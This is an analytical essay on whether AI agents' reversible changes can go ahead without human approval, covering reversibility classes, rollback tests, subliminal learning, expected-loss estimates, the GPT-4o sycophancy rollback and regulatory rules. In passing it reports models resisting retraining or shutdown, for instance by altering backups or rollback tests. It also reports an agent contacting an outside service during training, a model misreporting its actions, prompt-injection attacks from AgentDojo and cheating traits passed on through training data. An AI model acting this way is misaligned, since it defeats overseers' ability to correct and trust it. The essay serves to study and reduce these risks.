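The five Reversibility Classes that Waghmare and Sufi propose combine restoration and compensation in one scale, with a suggested policy for each class:

| Class | What someone can do afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs restoring | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Put the earlier state back exactly | Act, then notify someone |
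| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable equivalent through a known step at a limited cost | Ask first, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Neither recall the effect nor make up for it | Never act autonomously |

R1 is the class that matters most for changes without approval. It covers only exact restoration, which requires a full record, existing authority and no outside observer. A log of everything an agent did can provide the record without meeting either of the other two requirements.

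As in *L3M*, the least reversible effect determines the rating, and an action that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. Deliberately sending content to an outsider is also R4, even if the sender can later delete the message, so the agent's forty replies about cancellation were R4. Similarly, when an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside service on 20 September 2026, stopping the run did not undo the contact. The hotel fee might be R2, but only if the company has worked out what full compensation could cost. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund command alone doesn't show this, as the overdraft charge illustrates.

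They applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 of the tools R0, mostly because these only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 (about 15%) exactly restorable. If those ratings are right, a rule that waives approval only for exactly restorable actions would exempt few of the tools that can change something. The counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

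The ratings are drafts that nobody has independently reviewed. Sufi went through 150 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, and reached a decision on 148. Of these decisions, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools rated restorable, and Sufi moved 30 of them to stricter classes. Some of the disagreement came from questions the definitions leave open, such as what counts as an outsider seeing a change. Until someone settles those questions and tests the tools, a rating of "restorable" is weak grounds for skipping approval.

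An operator could instead rely on the hints that toolmakers supply. The protocol lets toolmakers declare whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools and found that 118 differed from their own ratings. In 20 cases the hints would have let an action go ahead where the ratings required approval, and in 41 cases the hints would have required approval where the ratings did not. The hints also cannot show that an action can be compensated. The protocol warns operators not to trust the hints unless they trust whoever wrote them.

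### When other people have built on the change

Suppose a colleague added a paragraph about travel insurance to the help page after the agent had inserted the wrong deadline. Restoring the morning's copy would remove both changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of handling this. The simplest restored the whole saved file. A more cautious method restored it only if nobody had edited the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's edit.

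| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves it for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves it for a person | Leaves it for a person |

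Each method gave the same result on all four test files, but the files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the tests are closer to one demonstration than four. The results still show that making a change without approval may create work for a person afterwards. The two cautious methods protect the colleague's paragraph partly by handing the difficult cases to someone else.

Undo commands in other software can reverse the wrong change or restore only part of the earlier state. A common way to undo in Git is to step back one saved version. In one test, a colleague had saved a version after the agent's, so this step removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. In another test, the agent saved a version while Git was merging two lines of work. The draft ratings listed saving a version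 as restorable, but the undo brought back the files without the markers showing that a merge was under way.

Comparing a restored system with its saved state can miss the loss of later work. In one database test, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table, including the colleague's row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so it would have passed a drill that only compared the restored state with the saved one. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat the survival of later work as a separate check. When they saved the old values and made the undo first check whether anyone had since changed the same row, it stopped if someone had and preserved later changes to other rows.

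The same action can be reversible in some circumstances and not in others. In tests with unsaved drafts, reopening a closed browser tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a more elaborate editor. Any single reversibility rating for "close a tab" would therefore be wrong in some cases.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results can't show how often a restoration fails in practice. They also made the edits one after another and didn't test what happens if a colleague is typing during the rollback.

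### Whether backups reduce the number of approvals

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the classes could spare people some approvals. They took records of 2,158 earlier runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often different policies would have required it to pause and ask. About half the runs came from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Wang and Qi used, and the rest came from AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. There were 1,209 runs without an attack and 949 with one.

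The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible:

| Policy | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in the 1,209 runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility Classes with backups of private files | 29 | 1,903 |

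The classes caught every identifiable attack action because of an extra rule about sessions. Once an agent has read any data, the software treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, since a web address can carry information. When the researchers counted fetching a page as ordinary reading instead, all 11 additional catches disappeared and the figure fell back to 18. The result is a good reason to be suspicious of web requests, but it gives little support to the classes as a whole.

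The classes produced nine more approval requests than the simple rule of asking before every write, though both policies averaged about 1.57 requests per run. Waghmare and Sufi had proposed that the classes would reduce the number of requests, and they report that the data don't support this.

The last row is the most relevant to the case for reversibility. Under that policy, the software saves a copy before an agent adds text to a private file, so the agent can proceed without asking. This eliminated only one of 1,904 approval requests in the runs without attacks, and 14 in the runs with attacks, where a pause would have been more useful. Backups did so little because agents in these benchmarks mostly change bookings, accounts and messages, which a saved file can't restore. A coding agent that works on its own copy of the files would presumably benefit much more.

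The comparison used recordings, so for all four policies, nobody knows what the agents would have done after a pause or whether the person asked would have made the right decision.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message) from the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. Claude classified each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation, and judged 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, although Claude sometimes saw a person's involvement where there was none.

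Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a large deployment can make many of them. If each of the invented company's 300 agents makes 100 calls a day, 240 of the 30,000 daily calls would be irreversible. Longer tasks are also more likely to include one. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55). They probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the true share of 100-call tasks that include one should be lower.

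The company's own rate is likely to be higher than 0.8%. Software engineering accounts for almost half of the calls in the sample, and programming tasks with many repeated file edits count more heavily than short ones, whereas customer-service agents write to customers all day. In the airline runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, their policy would have required approval for 332 of 1,678 calls, or about 20%. That figure isn't directly comparable because it includes actions that someone could compensate for, but at that rate the company would have about 6,000 actions a day that no engineer could simply undo.

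The 0.8% figure is also uncertain. Anthropic could check Claude's classifications only against internal data, because privacy rules kept its staff from reading customers' conversations. Claude saw each call in context but couldn't reliably tell a real action from a test. Anthropic also couldn't link calls into complete sessions, and a series of calls that each look harmless might together do something irreversible, such as gradually overwriting every copy of a record.

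The old version would have taken many of the same irreversible actions that the system takes during a faulty period, so the fault does not cause all of them. The prompt edits that Wang and Qi tested changed about 17% of outcomes.

Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without approval more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. The company concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is reasonable for the 99% of calls that someone can put right, but for the rest, intervening after the action is too late.

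### Outputs that become training data

If the company trains its next support model on the 500 stored conversations, the new model may learn the false cancellation deadline from any that state it. The company can search for those passages and delete them. But a series of experiments suggests that a model's traits can also pass to another model through text that never mentions them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

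Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. In their basic experiment, they instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

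van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with freely available models and extended it to actors and politicians. The most striking result came from a version of Qwen, a model developed by Alibaba. One student trained on 10,000 lists from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The effect was far from uniform. Students of the teachers that loved dogs, elephants and tigers named those animals less often than the comparison student did, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect at all.

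More worrying traits can spread in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They altered a teacher model to cheat in nearly every game, then trained students on 100,000 lists of numbers it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training. Students of ordinary or randomly altered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase.

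Those students were trained not only on the numbers but also to match the probabilities that the teacher gave, at each point, to its 32 most likely next words or symbols. A company that keeps only transcripts wouldn't have those probabilities. But Dubiński and colleagues also found an effect with plain text. They trained a teacher to count letters and collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a student trained on the original model's answers didn't improve. Another trait, answering in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, took 50 times as much data to pass on when the student saw only the text.

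The strength of the effect depends heavily on whether teacher and student come from the same base model, meaning the model that developers start from before further training. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, and Dubiński and colleagues got the same result when they trained a model called Nemotron on the letter-counting answers from Qwen. It scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared base isn't strictly necessary, but that it makes a large difference. They ran thousands of trials with small models, and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did:

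| Teacher and student | Share of trials | Median increase in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The invented company would meet the condition without trying, because the faulty agent and its replacement run on the same model. Like the teacher's preference for owls, the fault comes from an instruction added to an otherwise normal model.

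However, researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a fragile by-product of training with LoRA, a common type of adapter. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also faded when they used the student with different standing instructions from those it had trained with. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under its training instructions, but in only 12.9% when they removed those instructions, not far above the original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation. The sensitivity to instructions gives a company only limited reassurance, because a support model would often run with instructions similar to those in its training conversations.

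Deleting suspicious examples may not help, because the trait can be hard to see in the data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More elaborate methods can do better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, which approximately recovered the teacher's instructions from its number lists. It worked even on data that had barely changed the student models, which suggests that a dataset can contain a trait without every model trained on it acquiring it.

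The risk from one faulty morning is probably small. The experiments used thousands of examples, all from the altered teacher, while the company's 500 conversations would be mixed with many more from normal days. A fault that went unnoticed for months across all 300 agents would be much closer to the experimental conditions.

If the company records which version of an agent produced each conversation, it can leave everything a faulty version wrote out of its training data, without deciding which passages look suspicious. If a new model has already trained on the conversations, restoring the old agent won't fix the new model. The company has to return the new model to a checkpoint from before that training and repeat the later work. It can do this only for its own models, so it also needs to know whether it has shared the conversations with anyone else.

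## Estimating the harm a reversible change can still cause

An operator who can restore an agent's old version still needs some idea of how much harm a bad change could do first. A faulty edit to an agent that serves thousands of customers can cost more in a day than an irreversible change to a little-used tool ever will. A rough formula for the expected loss puts both on the same scale:

expected loss = p × [h × (time to notice + time to restore) + r + q × H]

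- p is the chance that the change is bad.
- h is the harm a bad change does each day while it is live.
- r is the harm that continues after a rollback, such as a deadline that a misled customer has already missed.
- q is the chance that the rollback fails or that nobody carries it out.
- H is the further loss if the bad change then stays.

Everything inside the brackets is conditional on the change being bad. This matters most for q, because a bad change may be harder to roll back than a typical one.

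### Two invented cases

Suppose a company is considering a reversible edit to a busy public agent and an irreversible change to a minor internal tool. All the figures are invented.

| | Reversible edit to a busy public agent | Irreversible change to a minor internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| h | £100 a day | £1 a day |
| Time to notice and restore | 4 days | 4 days |
| r | £50 | £0 |
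| q | 0.01 | 1 |
| H | £10,000 | £200 |
| Expected loss | 0.05 × (400 + 50 + 100) = £27.50 | 0.05 × (4 + 0 + 200) = £10.20 |

Nobody can restore the internal tool, so its four days are only the time before people notice the fault, and H covers everything after that.

The reversible edit has the higher expected loss, so a rule based only on reversibility would allow it and hold the less harmful change for approval. Being able to undo a change makes that change much safer, but not necessarily safer than a different change. If nobody could undo the edit to the public agent, q would be 1 and the expected loss would be £522.50. If the company could undo the change to the internal tool 99% of the time, the expected loss from that change would fall to £0.30.

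If the company could notice a fault in the public agent and restore the old version in about 13 hours, the edit's expected loss would drop to £10.20, the same as the tool's. A faster recovery would make the edit's expected loss lower than the tool's.

The estimate also helps decide which changes are worth a reviewer's time. Suppose a ten-minute review costs £8 and catches half of all bad changes. Reviewing the edit to the public agent would save £13.75 on average, more than the review costs, while reviewing the change to the internal tool would save only £5.10. This leaves out the harm from delaying a good change, which could exceed the cost of the review if the change repairs a fault already harming customers.

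### Choosing the numbers

Engineers who run large online services already make estimates like this. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022) describes how Google's reliability engineers list the ways a service could fail, then estimate how often each failure would happen, how many users it would affect, and how long it would take to detect and repair. One of its examples is a new release that breaks a small set of requests, goes unnoticed for a day and then needs only a quick rollback. Google Cloud's *Know thy enemy* combines likelihood and impact into an expected loss, which a team can compare with the minutes of downtime per year it will accept.

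Sachto's definitions of the two times are useful for AI systems too. The time to detect runs until a person knows about the problem, so it includes any delay in processing logs and any time engineers lose because they receive too many alerts. The time to repair runs until users are no longer affected, which can be much later than when an engineer issues the command.

Her method stops counting at that point. This is reasonable for a web page that failed to load, because the visitor can load it again. But an AI agent may have given someone false information or sent money to the wrong account, so the formula also needs r. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* observes that some effects fade once their cause stops, while others last unless someone reverses them. For example, a customer's irritation at a rude reply might fade within a week, but a missed cancellation deadline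 would not correct itself.

A company with few past incidents will have trouble estimating how long a fault lasts. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to show that average recovery times are a poor basis for decisions about incidents. Trying several durations is safer. The three faults in Anthropic's coding agent in 2026 lasted 34, 15 and four days, which would put the expected loss from the edit to the public agent at £177.50, £82.50 or £27.50. The invented case therefore assumes that the company would reverse a faulty edit in four days, as Anthropic did in the quickest of its three reversals.

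### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how the formula applies to a real system and how hard some of its terms are to measure. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, began the full rollback on 28 April and finished it about a day later. Most users therefore had the faulty version for up to four days, though the stopgap instructions reduced the harm on the last day.

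Before the release, OpenAI had little reason to think that p was high. It builds each update from many small adjustments to the training process, which it tests separately and then combines. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

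The tests before release couldn't show this, because none measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and some were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI hadn't yet made this research part of its release process. The expert testers, whose warning OpenAI discounted, didn't explicitly report sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

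OpenAI noticed the fault by monitoring usage and user reports over the weekend. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Users who found the model strangely flattering therefore hadn't been told it had changed, which may have made some slower to complain.

Restoring the old model could not undo what people had already done. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) cites an unverified Reddit post in which a user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. That person might never ask ChatGPT about the medicine again, and so never learn that a later version would have answered differently.

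The rollback may also have left traces of the faulty version in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, and neither of its two posts mentions removing the memories that version had stored. Users presumably also kept rating answers while it was in use. If OpenAI trained a later model on those ratings without separating them out, it would again reward the flattery that users had liked.

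Neither post estimates the harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a rare bad outcome could have affected many of them. But to estimate h, OpenAI would have needed to know how many people acted on bad advice and what happened to them. Ratings are a poor guide to this, since a person who just got the answer they hoped for is likely to rate it well. After an incident like this, an operator can measure the time to notice and the time to restore quite accurately but may still be unable to give values for h or r.

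### How long a fault stays hidden

Software that monitors computer systems often misses faults in AI systems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services, from June 2020 to February 2024:

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
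|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not software | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to bring an incident under control, in units that hide the true figures | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Part of the gap may close as the AI services mature, since nearly half were still in development or preview. Another part comes from what the software measures. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A request fails if it times out or another service refuses it. A fluent answer with the wrong cancellation deadline counts as a success, so this monitor would not have caught the cancellation edit at the invented company. Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones to report wrong or low-quality answers.

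Only 14.5% of the serious AI incidents analysed in detail involved invalid output. The rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. The averages in the table may therefore understate how long it takes to notice that an agent has started giving bad answers. All the incidents also come from one company.

Complaints are slow to reveal a problem because there are always some. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company eventually found three separate infrastructure bugs.

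More testing before release helps only if the tests measure what the change harms. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing the agent's instructions one line at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop in quality. The company withdrew the word limits at once.

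A fault of that size can stay hidden for a long time in an agent with few customers. Suppose an edit reduces the share of customers whose problem the agent solves from 70% to 67%. The company would need about 3,750 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agent that has 100 conversations a day would take more than five weeks to collect that many with one version, and if a program edits the agent every night, each version gets only 100.

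The company would learn much faster if it made the same edit to all 300 agents. With 30,000 conversations a day, it could collect 3,750 in three hours. If it released the edit to three agents first, the same test would take more than 12 days. Either way, the same number of customers would talk to a possibly faulty agent before the company had its answer.

Gradual release, which Sachto recommends, helps mainly with delays that don't depend on the number of conversations. If complaints take a day to reach an engineer, a faulty version running on all 300 agents handles another 30,000 conversations, compared with 300 for one running on three agents.

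Some faults are much easier to detect than a slight decline in quality. A forbidden connection, for example, either happens or doesn't, so software can look for it directly. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, OpenAI's new monitoring system still took 15 minutes to catch the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, which was too late to prevent the contact.

An operator also shouldn't rely on an agent to report its own mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because, in tests, the model did not always tell users honestly what it had done. An automated judge that gives every input the same score, as one did on the platform Wang and Qi studied, will never flag a problem either, however long the company waits.

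### Why nobody may carry out the rollback

A restore drill tests only whether an engineer can undo a change, but q depends just as much on whether the company will decide to undo it.

Users may prefer the faulty version. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release liked it, and OpenAI later admitted that it had given too much weight to such short-term reactions. If a company restores a less agreeable version, some customers will see this as a loss, since they may have grown fond of the new version's manner or adapted their work to it. The longer the new version stays live, the more customers will have done so. Slow detection therefore increases both q and the harm done before the change is reversed.

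A rollback can also cost revenue. Suppose an overnight edit makes the invented company's agent imply that a paid room upgrade is compulsory, which harms customers but brings the company an extra £2,000 a week. A manager who looks only at the accounts will see no fault, and even one who suspects a problem has a financial reason to ask for more evidence before reversing the edit. The engineer could restore the old instructions in a minute, but q would be high because nobody would tell them to do it.

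A change that does some good is harder to reverse, even without a financial motive to keep it. Anthropic lowered its coding agent's default reasoning level because the higher level sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. The lower level also made customers' usage allowances last longer. Making the setting more visible changed little because most users kept the default, and the company restored the higher level only after more complaints.

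Sometimes it isn't clear which version is the faulty one. Infobae reports that OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter. But the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Restoring the 7 October version would reduce these errors but also bring back the flattery. A company in that position might reasonably keep the new version, so a technically simple rollback may never happen.

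The changed system may also resist being reversed. In recent experiments, mostly in artificial situations, some AI models have tried to avoid being retrained or shut down, for example by deceiving their developers. An agent that can edit its own code could prevent a rollback by altering its backups or the test that triggers one. An agent that talks to staff could argue that the new version works better. Neither would need to want to survive in any human sense. If an agent's goal is to solve as many customer problems as possible, and it predicts that the old version will solve fewer, then preventing the rollback serves that goal.

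All these obstacles are more likely with a bad change than with a harmless one. A typical drill uses a harmless edit that nobody is attached to, that earns nothing and that gives the agent no reason to object. If drills fail 1% of the time, q could still be 10% for bad changes. For the busy public agent, this would raise the expected loss from £27.50 to £72.50.

### Low-stakes settings

The argument for letting reversible changes go ahead assumes that a few bad decisions do little damage before someone can correct the system. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), makes this assumption precise in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain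 the system.

In such a setting, developers don't need to anticipate every difficult case in advance. If the system meets something new and handles it badly, they train it on what happened, and the losses in the meantime are small. Christiano's formal goal is for the system's total results over T decisions to fall short of an ideal system's by no more than an amount proportional to

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most harm any single decision can do, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the results of a given one. The product ρ × k is the harm the system can do before developers can correct it. It plays the same role as h × (time to notice + time to restore) in the expected-loss formula.

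Because the limit on the total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the limit on the average loss per decision shrinks over time. Suppose a decision can cost at most £1 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Leaving out the constant of proportionality, the limit after 10,000 decisions is 1 × 100 × 100 = £10,000, or £1 per decision. This guarantees nothing, because losing the maximum £1 on every decision would give the same total. After a million decisions, the limit is £100,000, or 10p per decision. Making ρ or k ten times larger would make the limit ten times larger.

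Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, not because he thinks the real world is low-stakes. He leaves catastrophes for separate work. The assumption requires, for example, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. If they could, developers might lose the chance to correct them. An AI system that opposes its own reversal is dangerous for the same reason.

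GPT-4o's update only partly fits the low-stakes assumption. Most of the flattering answers did little harm individually, and OpenAI corrected the model within days. But an answer that encourages someone to stop taking a necessary medicine could seriously harm that person. Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on the worst decisions the system might make, and averaging the harm over 500 million users can hide them.

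The argument also requires a good way to judge the system's decisions, because frequent correction improves a system only if those judgments are right. Christiano first supposes that developers can measure the value of each output exactly, then acknowledges that in reality they can't. OpenAI, for example, was already correcting its model with feedback from users, but some of that feedback favoured agreeable answers, so it probably pushed the model further in the wrong direction.

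The √T limit follows from standard theory for simple models whose training always leads towards a single best solution, but it has not been proved for neural networks. Christiano relies on the informal argument that something similar should hold for them. A commenter on his post has since argued that training methods have improved so much that the low-stakes problem is close to solved. If so, an operator has better grounds for allowing changes in settings that meet the low-stakes assumption, but still has to find out whether a particular setting meets it.

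### When the news has to arrive

Economists studied the value of keeping a choice open long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs justifies restricting the project in some important cases. The standard example is wild land that someone could develop now or later but never return to its natural state.

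Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in two periods. If the owner leaves the land alone in the first period, learns what it is worth and then chooses, the expected value is

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If the owner leaves it alone but learns nothing before choosing, it is

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

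B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in each period, 0 means leaving the land alone, and 1 means developing it. θ is the unknown fact that determines what each option is worth, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The first value can never be lower than the second, because someone who knows θ can always pick the better option. The difference, called the quasi-option value, is what the owner gains by learning θ before making an irreversible choice.

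The same reasoning applies if the invented company considers deleting its agents' original notes on customers. Suppose keeping the notes costs £50 a month, and the company is planning for the next three months. There is a 10% chance that a regulator will ask for the notes, which would make them worth £900. Otherwise they are worthless. The company will learn in a month whether the regulator will ask for them.

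| Plan | Average benefit in the first month | Average benefit in the next two months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | £50 saved | £100 saved | £150 |
| Wait a month, then choose without news | £0 | the larger of 0.1 × 900 and 100, which is £100 | £100 |
| Wait a month, then choose with news | £0 | 0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × 100 = £180 | £180 |

The company should delete the notes now if it expects no news, but wait if it will know what the regulator wants within a month. The news is worth £80 to it, the difference between the last two rows. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the decision maker's ignorance can't be resolved. Fisher adds that information has value only if the decision maker is still free to act on it.

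A saved copy of an agent has value under the same conditions. Suppose a bad edit costs £100 a day for 100 days, until the company replaces its booking system and the fault no longer matters. If the company restores the old version on day 4, it prevents £9,600 of harm. Restoring it on day 50 prevents £5,000. After day 100, the copy is worth nothing, even though it still works. The copy is worth nothing from the start if the fault does all its damage at once, for example by giving customers the wrong price during a one-day sale that ends before anyone notices.

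Nobody will roll back a fault that nobody notices, so q must include the chance that a fault is never noticed. Detection therefore appears twice in the expected-loss formula. If the company never notices 30% of bad edits to its busy public agent, q is at least 0.3 and the expected loss rises from £27.50 to £172.50.

Arrow and Fisher's result gives a reason to be more careful with irreversible choices than a comparison of average outcomes would suggest. It doesn't show that a reversible choice is harmless while it lasts, so it doesn't support the rule that reversible changes need no approval. In their model, the owner who waits loses only the income from developing the land. But a company that deploys a reversible change exposes its customers to that change while it waits for more information.

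The value of keeping options open, called quasi-option value, can also be smaller than the uncertainty about the harm itself. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value was a reason to conserve more forest, but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. Few other studies have measured this. If the same holds for AI systems, an operator may gain more by estimating the harm from a day of bad answers than by making rollback slightly more reliable.

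### How small changes add up

A small expected loss per change can add up when the platform makes hundreds of changes. Suppose every nightly edit to the invented company's 300 agents had the same figures as the edit to the busy public agent. An expected loss of £27.50 per edit would come to £8,250 a night. About 15 edits a night would be bad, and since each takes four days to notice and undo, around 60 faulty edits would be live at any time. Each edit has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being both bad and impossible to roll back, so with 300 edits a night, the company would lose £10,000 this way about once a week.

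Changes can also be too small to notice individually. Suppose an agent solves the problems of 70% of customers, and each night's edit lowers that share by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting one such edit would take over three million conversations with each version. After 100 nights, the share has fallen to 60%, and a company that kept the first version could detect the decline by comparing about 350 conversations with each of the first and last versions.

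An automated gate can apply its rule correctly and still let small losses add up. The gate described in *Infinity Machine* accepts an edit if performance falls by no more than 0.03. If it compares each edited version with the one just before it, ten accepted edits in a row could reduce performance by as much as 0.30.

Christiano saw the same danger on a larger scale. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in small steps over thousands of days. An AI system could still do great harm if people didn't understand what it was doing, because the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Each step might be reversible, but people would have no reason to reverse any one of them.

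Changes that are harmless separately can also cause harm together, as the GPT-4o update showed. Anthropic found that its instruction to keep answers short made the coding agent's work worse when combined with other instruction changes. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent that changes once a night reaches ten edits in ten days, and ten edits have 45 possible pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more.

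When several edits cause a problem together, the operator may not find a single faulty edit to undo. Removing any one of them might fix the problem, or removing just one might not be enough. The operator can return to a version from before all of them, but this also discards every improvement made since. The more improvements would be lost, the harder it is to choose this option, so a long series of changes that were each easy to undo can produce a system that nobody is willing to roll back.

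## Writing a rule for changes that need no approval

A company that can't read 300 edits a night can still decide beforehand which kinds of edit it will accept. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have written rules that let certain changes to some AI systems go ahead without a new decision each time, and IT departments have used such rules for much longer. The question here is whether any of these rules exempts a change because someone could undo it.

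### Limits agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change to a device can require a new application. Because manufacturers may want to retrain AI-enabled devices often, they can include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the future modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), writing about an earlier version of the guidance, describes changes under such a plan as "pre-authorized". Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer then needs no new application for each covered change, but some modifications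 still require one.

A manufacturer could include a rollback procedure among its methods, and this might help persuade the FDA to accept the plan. But the exemption covers only changes the FDA has reviewed in advance, so an unplanned change doesn't qualify just because the manufacturer can reinstall the old software.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems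 that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider must also have assessed them in advance, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128*. Neither article mentions reversibility.

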